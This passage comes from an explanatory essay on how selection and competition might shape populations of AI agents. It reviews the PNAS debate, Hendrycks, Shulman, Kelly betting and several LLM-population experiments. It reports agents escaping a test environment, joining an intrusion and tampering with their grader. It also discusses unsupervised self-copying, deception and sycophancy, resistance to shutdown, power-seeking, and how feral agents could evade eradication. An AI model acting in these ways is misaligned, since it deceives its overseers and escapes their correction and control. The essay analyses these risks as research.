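Deception would make breeding harder still, since an agent that understood the selection criteria might hide disqualifying traits. Boudry and Friederich consider this argument close to circular, because an agent would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish. Selection would first have to build up that selfishness over many generations without the designers noticing and responding. They are right that the argument does not explain where selfishness comes from, but it could come from something other than selection, such as a flaw in training. Selection could then preserve it if breeders failed to detect it.

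Müller and colleagues reply that deception, however it arises, gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help them gain the ability to copy themselves with variations. Boudry doubts that current models deceive in the relevant sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings benefits from the deception because the genes for the pattern spread if it works. He says a language model gains nothing comparable, since its future copies do not depend on whether it fools anyone.

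This seems too strong. If users prefer a model that flatters them, its developer will sell more of it and may train the next version to behave similarly. Boudry himself says that the pressure to make AI helpful has made it sycophantic. Such flattery can spread by misleading the people who select models, even if the models have no intention to deceive. Boudry is more convincing when he says that laboratories retrain models once they notice dishonest behaviour, which selects against dishonesty they can detect.

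### Self-copying without evolution

Müller and colleagues report that language models have copied themselves to other machines without human supervision. They say that this self-copying is not yet a result of evolution but makes an ecosystem scenario possible. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment. The evaluation group METR examined the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026).

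Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, another letter to PNAS, suggest how to tell when a system has crossed the line. Regulators should check whether it can:

- start new copies of itself
- keep changes to its instructions, memory, tools or code and pass them on
- generate new variants
- undergo selection, whether by markets, tests or success at evading removal
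- reach an environment in which it can act, such as cloud computers or the web

Evolution would require a lasting population of copies that meets Lewontin's conditions: variation, heredity, and differences in reproduction that depend on inherited traits. A model that copies itself once has not shown that it can produce such a population, and agents that leave a test environment may not reproduce at all. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* sets a stricter requirement for computers to evolve into humans' successors. They would have to replicate with no human help while steadily getting better at replicating.

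Escaped agents would also have to support themselves. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of feral animals and plants, notes that domestication often makes organisms less able to thrive in the wild, although many have managed it. An AI agent outside its company's control would have to find computers to run on, by paying for them or stealing access. One reader of Boudry's essay adds that feral dogs are still much friendlier than wolves because their ancestors were bred to be friendly. Feral AI might at first be fairly docile for the same reason. How long that lasted would depend on whether docile agents spread as fast as others.

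Boudry thinks that some AI systems will probably go feral eventually, by accident or through deliberate release. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with domesticated AIs hunting the feral ones. According to the PNAS paper, an incomplete eradication campaign would favour the agents best at escaping it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees but points out that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He also rejects the comparison of the present moment with the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, because the coronavirus came from a lineage that had long evolved in the wild.

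Because the timing is uncertain, Müller and colleagues want governments to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that such caution also does harm, arguing that opposition to nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from air pollution. But he supports their proposal to ban the release of self-replicating agents. The two sides therefore agree more about what to do about feral AI than about how soon it might appear.

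### Heredity when copying is exact

Biological evolution depends on copying errors. Boudry and Friederich report that the machinery that copies DNA makes about one error per 100,000 letters, and that proofreading and repair reduce the rate in complex cells to one in ten billion or less. Error-correcting codes can keep copies of software virtually exact. Bostrom adds that designers of self-replicating machines could encrypt the control systems so that a random change would almost certainly destroy a machine instead of producing a new variety.

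These measures could prevent new kinds of agent from appearing through mutation, but variation has other sources. New abilities and recombined modules can have unforeseen effects, and Bostrom adds that agents may pick up ideas from others or develop a desire for growth as they mature.

These changes are not copying errors, so checking the copy against the original would not reveal anything wrong. Suppose an agent makes an exact copy of itself, and the copy spends ten years negotiating contracts while the original teaches mathematics. The two may develop quite different habits and priorities. If each then makes a thousand exact copies, those copies will inherit the differences.

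Agents could also acquire traits from unrelated systems, as bacteria pick up genes from other species. According to Stuff South Africa, the PNAS paper suggests that a language model could predict what it needs to survive, then find suitable code and add it to itself.

Bostrom suggests that an agent might guard against unwanted changes by giving a trusted friend, or an earlier copy of itself, the power to reverse them. This could help agents that want to keep their present values, but it would not restrain agents that welcome change. Reviewing changes would also take some time and computing power.

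A population with no new variants could still evolve if some of its first members already put growth above everything else. If these agents could copy their priorities exactly and keep them fixed, none of their descendants would turn to pursuits such as music, and the share of eudaemonic agents would keep falling instead of levelling off.

### How fast populations adapt

Deliberate changes replace random mutation as a source of variety, and they can also make adaptation much faster. Lo and Zhao quantify the difference in speed in a November 2026 model that compares Darwinian, Lamarckian and agent-directed adaptation.

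In the model, each individual chooses between two actions. One action succeeds if the next generation's environment is in state A, and the other if it is in state B. Those who choose correctly have m offspring and the rest have none. Everyone faces the same environment, so a lineage whose members all made the same choice would die out the first time it was wrong. It does better to divide its members between the two actions. If state A occurs with probability p and a fraction f of the lineage bets on it, the lineage's long-run growth rate is:

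`log m + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)`

The lineage grows fastest when f, the share of its members that bet on state A, equals p, the probability that A occurs. If A occurs 60 per cent of the time, the best share is 60 per cent.

Lo and Zhao suppose that the probability of state A suddenly rises from 40 to 60 per cent. One individual in 10,000 already belongs to a lineage that divides its bets in the new ideal proportion, while the rest still follow the old one. The old behaviour now lowers the growth rate by about 0.081 per generation.

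In the Darwinian case, the better-adapted lineage's odds rise by about 8 per cent a generation, so it takes about 110 generations to reach half the population. In the Lamarckian case, each generation of the other lineage passes on behaviour that is a tenth closer to the ideal. In the agent-directed case, the other lineage tries variants, and each variant first closes a random part of the gap to the ideal, up to half. An evaluator picks the best variant, which then learns as in the Lamarckian case. The table gives the average number of generations before the population's loss of growth falls to a given fraction of its initial level.

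| Type of adaptation | Loss falls to 10% | Loss falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | 125 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 11 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| Agent-directed, ten variants | 2.0 | 3.9 |

Going from one variant to ten saves only a couple of generations, because no variant can close more than half of the gap. With these numbers, Lamarckian adaptation would be slower in the long run than Darwinian adaptation if learning closed less than about 8 per cent of the gap each generation. Slow learners improve just enough to reduce their rivals' advantage, so selection takes longer to replace them.

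The figures are in generations, not days, and a generation takes longer if an agent has to test its variants one after another. The model's assumptions also favour agents that search, because every variant is an improvement and the evaluator always recognises the best one. The model therefore illustrates how large the difference in speed could be, but does not predict how fast real AI systems will adapt.

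Boudry and Friederich are hopeful because AI systems might direct their own change. Human planning has already replaced much of natural selection in farming, medicine and culture, and they expect greater intelligence to continue the trend. They ask why a superintelligent AI would leave its own development to a blind and clumsy process when it could design its successors.

It probably would not, but in a multipolar future each lineage could plan only for itself. Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target, which guides its lineage towards behaviour that does not maximise growth. More search then brings the lineage to that behaviour sooner, and a lineage with growth-maximising behaviour eventually outgrows it.

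Suppose the ideal proportion is still 60 per cent, but the searching lineage aims for 50 and soon gets close. A rival that bets in the ideal proportion and starts as one individual in 10,000 would then need roughly 450 generations to make up half the population. If the searching lineage aimed for 59 per cent, the rival would need more than 40,000 generations.

In the model, agents pursue the wrong target by mistake, but if agents knowingly accepted slower growth to pursue something else, their share would shrink in the same way. With foresight, they could notice this and change their plans. If they did not, selection would continue between lineages even though intelligent planning had replaced it within each one.

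## Which traits competition would favour

Hendrycks predicts that the AI agents that spread most widely will be selfish. He expects them to deceive people, resist being switched off and seek power, because agents that do so are more likely to be kept and copied. An agent that only seems useful can sell as well as one that is. A company will hesitate to switch off an agent that has become part of its daily operations. An agent that gains money and influence can do more for its owner, who then relies on it more.

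He also expects loosely constrained agents to beat strictly constrained ones. If one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it, the second agent can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that gives it an advantage.

How often fraud benefits an agent depends on the other parties. If each fraud earns 1 unit and detection costs the agent a contract worth 50, fraud speeds up its growth only if the chance of detection is below about 2 per cent. The option to cheat can even be a handicap, because a customer who can verify that an agent never cheats may trust it with work that no one would give to a rival that might.

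### From "copied more" to "selfish"

Hendrycks illustrates selfishness with lions, which kill cubs fathered by other males so that the mothers will mate again sooner, and with cuckoos, which trick other birds into raising their young. But many organisms spread by being useful. Flowers feed the bees that carry their pollen, and wheat covers much of the world's farmland because people eat it. A trait can therefore get an agent copied more without harming anyone.

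The argument also requires that agents can often grow faster by taking from others than by serving them. This is plausible where the victims cannot notice, refuse or retaliate, but much less so where they can deal with someone else.

The word "selfish" also has two meanings. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, defines selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. This is close to the evolutionary meaning, in which behaviour is selfish if it raises the fitness of one's own lineage and lowers that of others. The other meaning refers to the motive of caring only about oneself.

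A mother who goes hungry so her child can eat has an unselfish motive. Selection favours such care because the child carries her genes. If she steals food from a neighbour's children to feed her own, she still acts out of love, but her behaviour is now selfish in the evolutionary sense. Someone who spends everything on personal pleasure and leaves no descendants has selfish motives but does nothing for their lineage.

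Hendrycks uses "selfish" to describe behaviour, not intent. He says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves a person jobless often behaves selfishly without intending to. A lineage of AI agents could therefore displace people even if every agent in it wanted to help its owner, and evidence of evolutionary selfishness would not show that the agents wanted power for themselves.

### Selection for pleasing people

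Some writers expect selection to make AI too accommodating. Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that organisms compete for resources because they must feed and repair themselves, and selection has given them a drive to do so. By contrast, data centre staff keep a language model running, and it produces answers for people. Since people choose models that satisfy them, Heylighen expects models to become submissive and sycophantic. Human Progress likewise considers current pressures to favour mostly the opposite of selfishness, because customers want friendly and accurate systems, and companies hurry to correct a chatbot that encourages suicide.

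This account is reasonable for products that people choose for themselves, but agents that please their users can still do harm. Heylighen notes that chatbots have encouraged users' paranoid and suicidal thinking by agreeing with it. An obedient agent may also harm outsiders if its owner wants it to. An owner who wants profits may prefer an agent that is good at acquiring contracts, servers and influence. Power-seeking could then spread because it is useful to owners, even if no agent pursues power for its own sake.

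The OpenAI agents that broke out of a test environment in July 2026 may have behaved harmfully without having a drive to survive. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) recounts that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Much of their activity was aimed at understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Agents rewarded for high scores could develop such habits without caring whether they survived, although the incident does not establish how these agents developed them.

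In 2026 Ramsey and Tao published "Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous" in *Philosophy of Science*. If selfishness means selfish motives, the obedient agent that harms outsiders is a simple example that supports the title's claim.

### Hamilton's rule and copies

Selection can favour costly help between relatives. In 1964, the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when this happens:

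`r × b > c`

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up and b is the number the recipient gains. Relatedness, r, measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the gene for helping. For full siblings r is one half, so selection favours helping a full brother only if he gains more than twice what the helper loses.

For two fresh copies of the same AI agent, relatedness (r) is close to 1. Selection then favours a copy that gives up its computer, or accepts deletion, whenever another copy can use the resources even slightly better. Between unrelated agents in a large, mixed population, r is about zero, so kin selection does not favour such sacrifices.

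If copies learn different habits over years of separate work, some may lose the disposition to help, which would lower r, their relatedness for this trait. The help must also benefit the lineage as a whole. If the lineage has a fixed number of computers, saving one copy only prevents the lineage from starting another.

Relatedness can be negative, which means the other party is less likely than average to share the trait. For a lineage with a share x of the population, relatedness to everyone else is −x/(1 − x). A lineage with 1 per cent has a relatedness of about −0.01 to its rivals. It would gain little by attacking one of them, because most of the benefit would go to the others. If there are only two lineages of equal size, relatedness is −1, and selection favours spending one unit of resources to destroy more than one unit of the rival's. A multipolar future with two or three huge lineages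 could therefore be more hostile than one with hundreds, even if all the agents were devoted to their own copies.

Hendrycks draws a similar lesson from chimpanzees, which cooperate within their troop and attack other troops. He doubts that kinship would help people, because AIs would be much more closely related to one another than to humans.

Some agents in the July incident helped others with no benefit to themselves, according to the investigation that Brennan and colleagues cite. This resembles what Hamilton's rule predicts for copies. It is weak evidence for kin selection, though, because the agents may have learned to be helpful in training.

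### Superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, applies this reasoning to emulations (uploaded minds). He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations that are ready to sacrifice themselves for their shared aims. He expects these groups to be much more productive than emulations that want to go on living.

Competition would favour emulations that don't resist deletion, partly because a superorganism could get more work out of them. People work far better when they are rested and interested, so a superorganism could save an emulation at its most productive moment, start a fresh copy from that point for every short job, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. A superorganism could also teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep those that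 learned most and delete the rest.

Shared loyalties would also reduce the need for policing. New copies start with the motives of the saved original, and the group can replace them before experience changes their values. If the group discovers a better way to train workers, it can limit how many copies it makes and keep the profits. If each emulation instead wanted as many descendants as possible, they would copy the improved worker until its wages collapsed.

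Even a small productivity advantage could be decisive once wages have fallen to the cost of running a worker, because the more productive lineage can then outbid the others for hardware. Shulman therefore expects superorganisms to dominate an unregulated market. Shulman's January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, extends the argument to intelligent software in general.

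If Shulman is right, selection would often work against self-preservation in individual agents, because a lineage would do better if its members accepted deletion when no longer needed. Hendrycks's prediction would then hold for the lineage as a whole, which would resist being shut down, but not for each copy.

Such readiness to die could make war more likely. Shulman imagines a power that can destroy its rival in a surprise attack but would lose 90 per cent of its own inhabitants. This would be a disaster for inhabitants who care mainly about their own survival, but a superorganism would lose only hardware and copies that it can soon replace.

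The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that sharing values is harder than Shulman assumes. Animals and human organisations achieve it on a small scale, within one brain or one team, but much less across a species or a nation. Agents adapt to their different jobs, and their values may diverge in the process. If a superorganism prevents this by always resetting its members to a single saved mind, it loses what they have learned. That mind may also be worse than a specialist at every task, even if it is the best on average.

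Hanson also argues that property rights, contracts and trade can provide most of the same gains. An emulation could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its computer. He concludes that groups with shared values might become somewhat larger than today's, but sees no reason for them to span a whole civilisation.

Shulman's disposable copies suit short, standard jobs, while Hanson's specialists suit varied work that requires long experience. Contracts also have to be enforced, which is easier within a state than between rival powers with no authority above them. Shared values would be most useful to such powers, for instance in an army that has to trust all its soldiers.

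### Cooperation with strangers

Boudry and Friederich note that altruism and cooperation evolve only under specific conditions. Between unrelated agents, the most important condition is that help is likely to be returned. Suppose two agents can help each other in every round, at a cost of c to the helper and a benefit of b to the recipient. Each stops helping for good if the other cheats, and after every round there is a probability w that they will meet again. An agent that always helps expects to gain (b − c)/(1 − w) in total. An agent that cheats at once gains b and nothing afterwards. Helping is better if:

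`w × b > c`

Competition can favour agents that help each other if they are likely enough to meet again. The condition is Hamilton's rule with the chance of another meeting in place of relatedness. If helping takes 1 unit from the helper and gives 3 to the recipient, that chance must be more than one in three. Reputation can favour cooperation in a similar way if future partners are likely to hear about cheating.

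Software agents could keep perfect records of past dealings, which would make cheating less attractive. But an agent could also escape a bad reputation by taking a new name, and a copy that will be deleted within the hour has no future dealings to protect. If customers hold the whole lineage responsible for each copy's behaviour, though, a copy that cheats can harm its close kin, so selection favours lineages whose copies stay honest with strangers until they are deleted.

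Reciprocity protects people less when they have little to give in return. Hendrycks expects AIs to cooperate with one another but eventually to gain as little from humans as humans gain from ravens. Even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade by concentrating on the work where their advantage is greatest, but this doesn't guarantee that the weaker party will earn enough to pay for food and housing.

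### Patience

Agents that neither cheat nor fight can still differ in how fast their wealth grows. Suppose two lineages begin with equal wealth and earn the same return on it, but the patient one consumes 2 per cent of its wealth each year and the impatient one consumes 4 per cent. The ratio of the patient lineage's wealth to the impatient one's then grows by about 2.1 per cent a year, and after 107 years the patient lineage owns 90 per cent of the total. The time needed is the same whether the return is 1 per cent or 20 per cent.

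Patience here means a willingness to put off consumption, which is any spending that brings no later income. In a market where people can safely keep and invest their savings, wealth steadily moves towards the more patient. Their advantage shrinks if large fortunes attract thieves or heavy taxes.

### The Kelly rule

A lineage also has to decide how much to risk. Suppose an agent can bet repeatedly, at even odds, on an event that happens 60 per cent of the time. Staking everything gives the highest average gain, but one loss ruins the agent. In 1956 the physicist John Kelly derived the stake that makes wealth grow fastest in the long run. An agent that stakes a fraction f of its wealth has 1 + f times as much after a win and 1 − f times as much after a loss. Its long-run growth rate per bet is therefore:

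`0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f)`

This is greatest when f is 20 per cent. The table gives the outcome of 100 bets if the agent wins exactly 60.

| Stake | Average gain per bet | Wealth after 60 wins and 40 losses (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 4% | 7.5 |
| 40% | 8% | 0.78 |
| 50% | 10% | 0.03 |
| 100% | 20% | 0 |

Agents that stake half their wealth lose almost everything in a typical run, but a few are so lucky that the average gain is still higher than for Kelly bettors.

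The Kelly rule applies to risks that affect all of a lineage's wealth at once. If thousands of copies make small bets on unrelated events and pool the results, good and bad luck cancel out, and the lineage grows fastest by choosing the bets with the highest average gain. Selection would therefore favour boldness in small, independent bets and caution towards anything that could ruin the whole lineage.

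### Whether markets reward accurate beliefs

Kelly bettors need to know the true odds. According to the market selection hypothesis, competition transfers wealth to investors with accurate beliefs until they dominate the market. *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), by the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley, examines when this is true.

The first case is complete markets, in which agents can trade claims on every possible future event. Long-run survival then depends only on how patient agents are and how accurate their beliefs are. Their attitudes to risk make no difference, but this result assumes that the economy's total resources are limited, and it may not hold if the economy keeps growing.

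A patient agent can make up for inaccurate beliefs by keeping more of its wealth. If an agent gives even odds to an event that happens 60 per cent of the time, its wealth grows about 2 percentage points more slowly per period than that of an agent that knows the true odds. But if the mistaken agent keeps 98 per cent of its wealth each period and the accurate agent keeps 96 per cent, their wealth grows at almost the same rate.

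The hypothesis can fail in incomplete markets, where agents cannot insure against or bet on some events. Suppose agents can only choose how much to put into one common fund. An agent that wrongly expects high returns may save more than one with accurate expectations, and so become richer. A multipolar future would probably have incomplete markets too. For example, no insurer could reliably pay out after a war that destroyed it. Accurate beliefs would usually help a lineage grow, but some useful errors could also spread.

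### Selection for following rules

Brennan and colleagues use the same kind of model as Lo and Zhao, in which only the copies that choose the rewarded action reproduce. In their version, the copies choose between completing a task and obeying a rule of conduct.

If the environment rewards the task 80 per cent of the time, the lineage again grows fastest when the same share of its copies choose the task and the other 20 per cent obey the rule. Copies then succeed only 68 per cent of the time on average, compared with 80 per cent if they always chose the task.

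This is the Kelly rule applied to copies instead of money. In the earlier bet, staking 20 per cent of one's wealth has the same result as betting 60 per cent on the event and 40 per cent against it.

The environment determines which behaviour spreads. In a test environment that rewards only completed tasks, a lineage that ignores the rule would take about 41 generations to grow from one copy in 10,000 to half the population, if the rest divided their choices 80 to 20. If its developer then released it into the environment that sometimes rewards obedience, the lineage would have about a one-in-ten chance of lasting ten generations.

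Brennan and colleagues also study agents that learn from experience. With enough experience, these agents come to choose each action about as often as the environment rewards it. Later training that rewards only task completion can undo this, though more slowly if the agent remembers a long history of earlier experience.

The fastest-growing lineage can still behave badly. If people never reward breaking a rule, that lineage never breaks it. But if fraud succeeds a tenth of the time in some situation and honesty succeeds the rest of the time, the lineage commits fraud a tenth of the time. This exact match depends on the assumption that unsuccessful copies leave no descendants. If they leave some, a lineage may grow faster by concentrating on the action that is rewarded more often.

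### Which traits depend on the selector

Competence, mostly accurate beliefs and avoidance of ruin would help a lineage grow faster in nearly any competitive environment, whether companies choose the agents or the agents copy themselves. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, considers a future in which AIs spread by designing successful descendants. In that future, skill at designing successors would also be widely favoured. Competition favours patience in whoever controls the savings, so if a company owns its agents and everything they earn, it favours patience in the company rather than in the agents.

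How agents treat others depends heavily on who selects them. Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) stresses that selection does not by itself make AIs selfish or dangerous. In a breeder scenario, where people control copying, customers can favour honest agents, and developers can discard agents that resist being switched off and even favour agents that report misconduct by their own copies. In an ecosystem scenario, where agents copy themselves and nobody sets the criteria, selection would tend to favour agents that protect their copies, in line with Hamilton's rule, and agents that took resources from people could use those resources to multiply.

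Deception can spread both when people breed agents and when agents compete in an open environment, as long as it succeeds often enough to outweigh the losses from being caught. Power-seeking can also spread in both cases, but breeders would favour it only if they benefited from the power or failed to notice the behaviour. Kindness towards people who have nothing to offer depends most on who or what does the selecting. Customers and voters can demand it, but neither kinship nor reciprocity would preserve it in an open environment.

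## Experiments with evolving populations of language-model agents

Arguments about selection among AI agents, including the exchange in PNAS, have relied mostly on biology and mathematical models. Since 2024, researchers have also run small experiments with language models. A model's behaviour depends heavily on its prompt, which researchers can easily copy, alter or delete. They can therefore set up a population that meets Lewontin's conditions and see which behaviour spreads.

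Some experiments described as evolution involve no selection on a population. In some, one agent rewrites its own instructions after seeing how it performed, and in others a developer trains a model on feedback. The difference matters because selection can favour a behaviour whose advantage no agent understands, whereas an agent that revises itself has to work out what would help it.

### Generosity in the donor game

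In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) ran an early experiment with selection on a population. Twelve agents play a game in which a donor gives some of its resources to a partner, who receives twice that amount. The group does best if everyone gives generously, but each agent does best by keeping its own resources while others give. Donors can see how their partner recently treated someone else, so a stingy agent may get a bad reputation. After 12 rounds, the richer half of the agents survive. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the game starts again. Each run lasts ten generations.

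Populations built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, while those built on GPT-4o became less generous. Among the Claude populations, cooperation grew in the three runs where agents initially gave away at least half their resources on average, and failed in the two where they initially gave away 44 and 47 per cent.

Selection may not have caused these changes. New Claude agents often gave more than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents often gave less. If newcomers lean towards generosity, a population will become more generous even if survival is random. Vallinder and Hughes did not run the experiment with random survival, so they could not measure this bias. They also told the agents that the best-performing half would survive, so the agents could plan for it.

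### A market in arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment without these two weaknesses. Each population consists of 20 agents that answer arithmetic questions such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents run on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differ only in their prompts. The first 20 prompts are variations on a short instruction to act as an assistant for an arithmetic service and submit an answer.

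Every agent starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one market, agents pay a fine of 500 for each wrong answer and can write as much as they like. In the other, nobody checks the answers, but agents pay 1 unit for each token they write. A token is a piece of text, typically a short word or part of a longer one.

An agent whose balance falls below zero goes bankrupt and leaves the population. To replace it, the experimenters' program picks one of the five most profitable survivors at random and has Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite that agent's prompt with some variation. The new agent gets the rewritten prompt and 1,000 units.

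Under these rules, a typical first-generation agent would go bankrupt in about five rounds in either market. The first agents were right 37 per cent of the time on average. At that rate, an agent in the market with fines would lose about 215 units a round, and it would have to be right 80 per cent of the time to break even. The first agents also wrote about 310 tokens per answer. At that length, an agent in the market with a token charge would lose about 210 units a round, and it would have to write no more than 100 tokens per answer to break even.

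Pilgrim and colleagues also ran a neutral control, with no payments and no bankruptcies. Two agents left at random each round, and the new agents inherited rewritten prompts from randomly chosen parents. Success made no difference to survival, so any trend must have come from the rewriting or from chance.

The experimenters ran each of the three conditions ten times, for 25 rounds per run. They used the same questions in all three, so question difficulty cannot explain the differences between conditions.

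| Condition | Accuracy, first and last round | p-value | Tokens per answer, first and last round | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% → 94% | 0.016 | 312 → 443 | 0.016 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 0.020 | 309 → 160 | 0.016 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 0.117 | 310 → 383 | 0.129 |

A p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a change at least this large, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. The values here include a correction for the number of tests in the study. For the fall in accuracy, the paper reports 0.020 in its table of tests and 0.016 in its text. All four changes in the two markets are significant, and neither change in the neutral runs is.

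The populations changed quickly. Accuracy in the market with fines reached 94 per cent after about 19 replacements per run, fewer than the number of agents in the population. Later prompts in that market included instructions to work step by step and double-check calculations. In the market with a token charge, typical instructions were "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

Selection was stronger where agents paid for tokens. In eight of those ten runs, all the final agents descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral runs.

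### The upward drift in the neutral runs

Accuracy also rose in the neutral runs, from 38 to 67 per cent. With only ten runs, this rise is not statistically significant, but Pilgrim and colleagues cannot rule out a bias in the rewriting. A model asked to vary a short prompt may tend to make it more elaborate, which may lead an agent to show more working.

The effect of selection is therefore better measured against the neutral runs, where final accuracy was 67 per cent, than against the first round. Fines raised final accuracy by 27 percentage points, to 94 per cent (p = 0.041), and the token charge lowered it by 57 points, to 10 per cent (p = 0.005). Measured against the first round, the same results would be a rise of 57 points and a fall of 27. If the drift is real, selection for short answers overcame a tendency in the opposite direction.

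The token charge also reduced token use, to 160 compared with 383 in the neutral runs (p = 0.002). But selection may explain little of the increase in token use in the market with fines, because the final figure of 443 is not significantly higher than the 383 in the neutral runs (p = 0.212).

### Correlated traits

In the market with a token charge, a wrong answer earned as much as a right one, so agents gained nothing from inaccuracy itself. Accuracy collapsed because a language model is much more likely to multiply five-digit numbers correctly if it writes out the steps, and agents had to pay for the tokens this used.

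Biologists call two characteristics correlated traits if they tend to change together under selection because they share an underlying mechanism. When selection acts directly on only one of them, a standard formula in quantitative genetics gives the expected change in the other per generation:

`change in accuracy = (heritable covariance of accuracy and token use) × (selection on token use)`

The covariance between token use and accuracy is positive if prompts that lead to longer answers also lead to more accurate ones. Selection on token use is negative if agents that write more are more likely to go bankrupt. If both hold, the product of the covariance and the selection is negative, so accuracy falls.

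Across all 1,751 agents in the experiment, those that used more tokens tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.82. The correlation was almost as strong in the neutral runs, at 0.78, so it comes from how the model works and not from the markets.

Correlated traits complicate Bostrom's premise that the things we value reduce fitness. Competition can remove a valued trait that does not itself reduce fitness, if the trait depends on something that does. It can also preserve a trait that it does not directly reward, as Carlsmith suggests it might preserve consciousness. In the market with fines, for example, prompts that told agents to explain their reasoning clearly did well, although buyers paid nothing for explanations.

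A change in technology can remove the tradeoff between short answers and correct ones. With a calculator, an agent could give answers that were both, but the agents in this experiment had only a tool for submitting answers.

Buyers could also protect accuracy by checking answers, though they might have to check often. Suppose agents pay one unit per token and a fine for each error that buyers catch. Based on the final averages in the two markets, a careful agent writes 443 tokens and is right 94 per cent of the time, while a silent one writes 160 and is right 10 per cent of the time. The careful agent pays 283 units more for tokens but makes 0.84 fewer errors per answer, so it does better only if the expected fine for an error is more than about 337 units. With a fine of 500, buyers would need to check about two-thirds of the answers.

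Competition made the agents more efficient if output means all answers, but less efficient if it means correct answers. Under the token charge, answers per 1,000 tokens rose from about 3.2 to 6.3, while correct answers per 1,000 tokens fell from about 1.2 to 0.6.

### Why the agents cannot have schemed

Nobody told the agents that they were in a market, what the payment rule was, or that they could go bankrupt. They received no feedback on their answers and kept no memory of earlier rounds. The model that rewrote the prompts had no information about the payments either. Agents in both markets began with the same kind of instructions and the same questions, so the populations could diverge systematically only because different prompts survived.

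Pilgrim and colleagues compare the cheap, useless agents to the selfish AIs that Hendrycks predicts. The result supports his claim that selection can produce selfish behaviour without selfish intent. But it also depended on a rule that rewarded wrong answers. This was a breeder scenario, in which people set the selection criteria, and they did so carelessly. Pilgrim and colleagues reply that token use costs money in most real systems, and that many buyers cannot or do not check the work. Agents that write working code would be fairly safe from this kind of decline, and safer than agents that give strategic advice, because a buyer can run the code.

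The experiment used one model and one kind of task, and Pilgrim and colleagues adjusted some settings after a pilot. The agents never traded or communicated, so the study cannot show how selection would affect bargaining or cooperation.

### Imitation among 512 users

Selection can also work through people who copy one another's choices. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulates 512 users, who each pick one of three models as an assistant and tell it to be selfish or collective-minded. Before the simulation, each model wrote 512 strategies as computer programs for each combination of attitude and game. The assistants play these programs against one another for 20 rounds.

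In one game, each player can keep 1 unit or contribute it to a common fund, which doubles all contributions and divides the result equally. In another, a disaster strikes unless half the players contribute. In the last, players harvest a shared resource that runs out if too many of them take too much.

After playing four games, each user compares results with one other user chosen at random, and may copy that user's model and attitude. The chance of copying is 50 per cent if they did equally well, and rises to 73 per cent if the other user did better by the largest margin the game allows. Occasional random changes keep every combination of model and attitude available. Willis and colleagues ran this process 100 times for each game and group size, with 2,000 generations in each run.

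| Game | Selfish users, groups of 4 | Selfish users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common fund | 60% | 89% | 65% | 4% |
| Avoiding a disaster | 82% | 91% | 57% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 44% | 81% | 91% | 15% |

Welfare here is the players' total payoff on a scale from the worst the game allows (0 per cent) to the best (100 per cent). In the common-fund game, players in groups of 64 ended up with about 1.04 units each per round, when they could have had 2.

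Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups did better because some consisted entirely of collective-minded assistants. These groups did well, and others imitated them. But in the common-fund game, players also lost more by contributing in large groups. A player who contributes 1 unit gets half of it back in a group of 4, but only about 3 per cent in a group of 64. The experiment changed group size and this loss together, so it does not separate their effects.

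In this simulation, users do all the selecting among a population of assistants. They start with different preferences but copy whatever earns more, and in large groups they mostly converge on selfish assistants that leave nearly everyone worse off. This is contrary to Boudry's argument that breeders with different tastes should produce many kinds of AI. Human control over which agents spread therefore does not ensure a good result if each person controls only one agent.

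However, the design makes cooperation difficult. The assistants are anonymous and cannot communicate, so none can build a reputation. Users care only about payoffs, and selection acts only on strategies that the models wrote in advance. When Willis and colleagues varied the strength of selection, larger groups still had a higher risk of poor outcomes. The researchers present the results as signs of risk, not as forecasts.

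### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) studied self-revision by one agent. In each of 50 scenarios, two language-model agents compete for a client's contract. In one, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and the other could finish in 10 days but would charge $6,500. Neither can meet both terms, so both have a reason to lie. The client, played by GPT-4o, sees only what the bidders say. A separate auditor, also GPT-4o, compares their statements with the truth.

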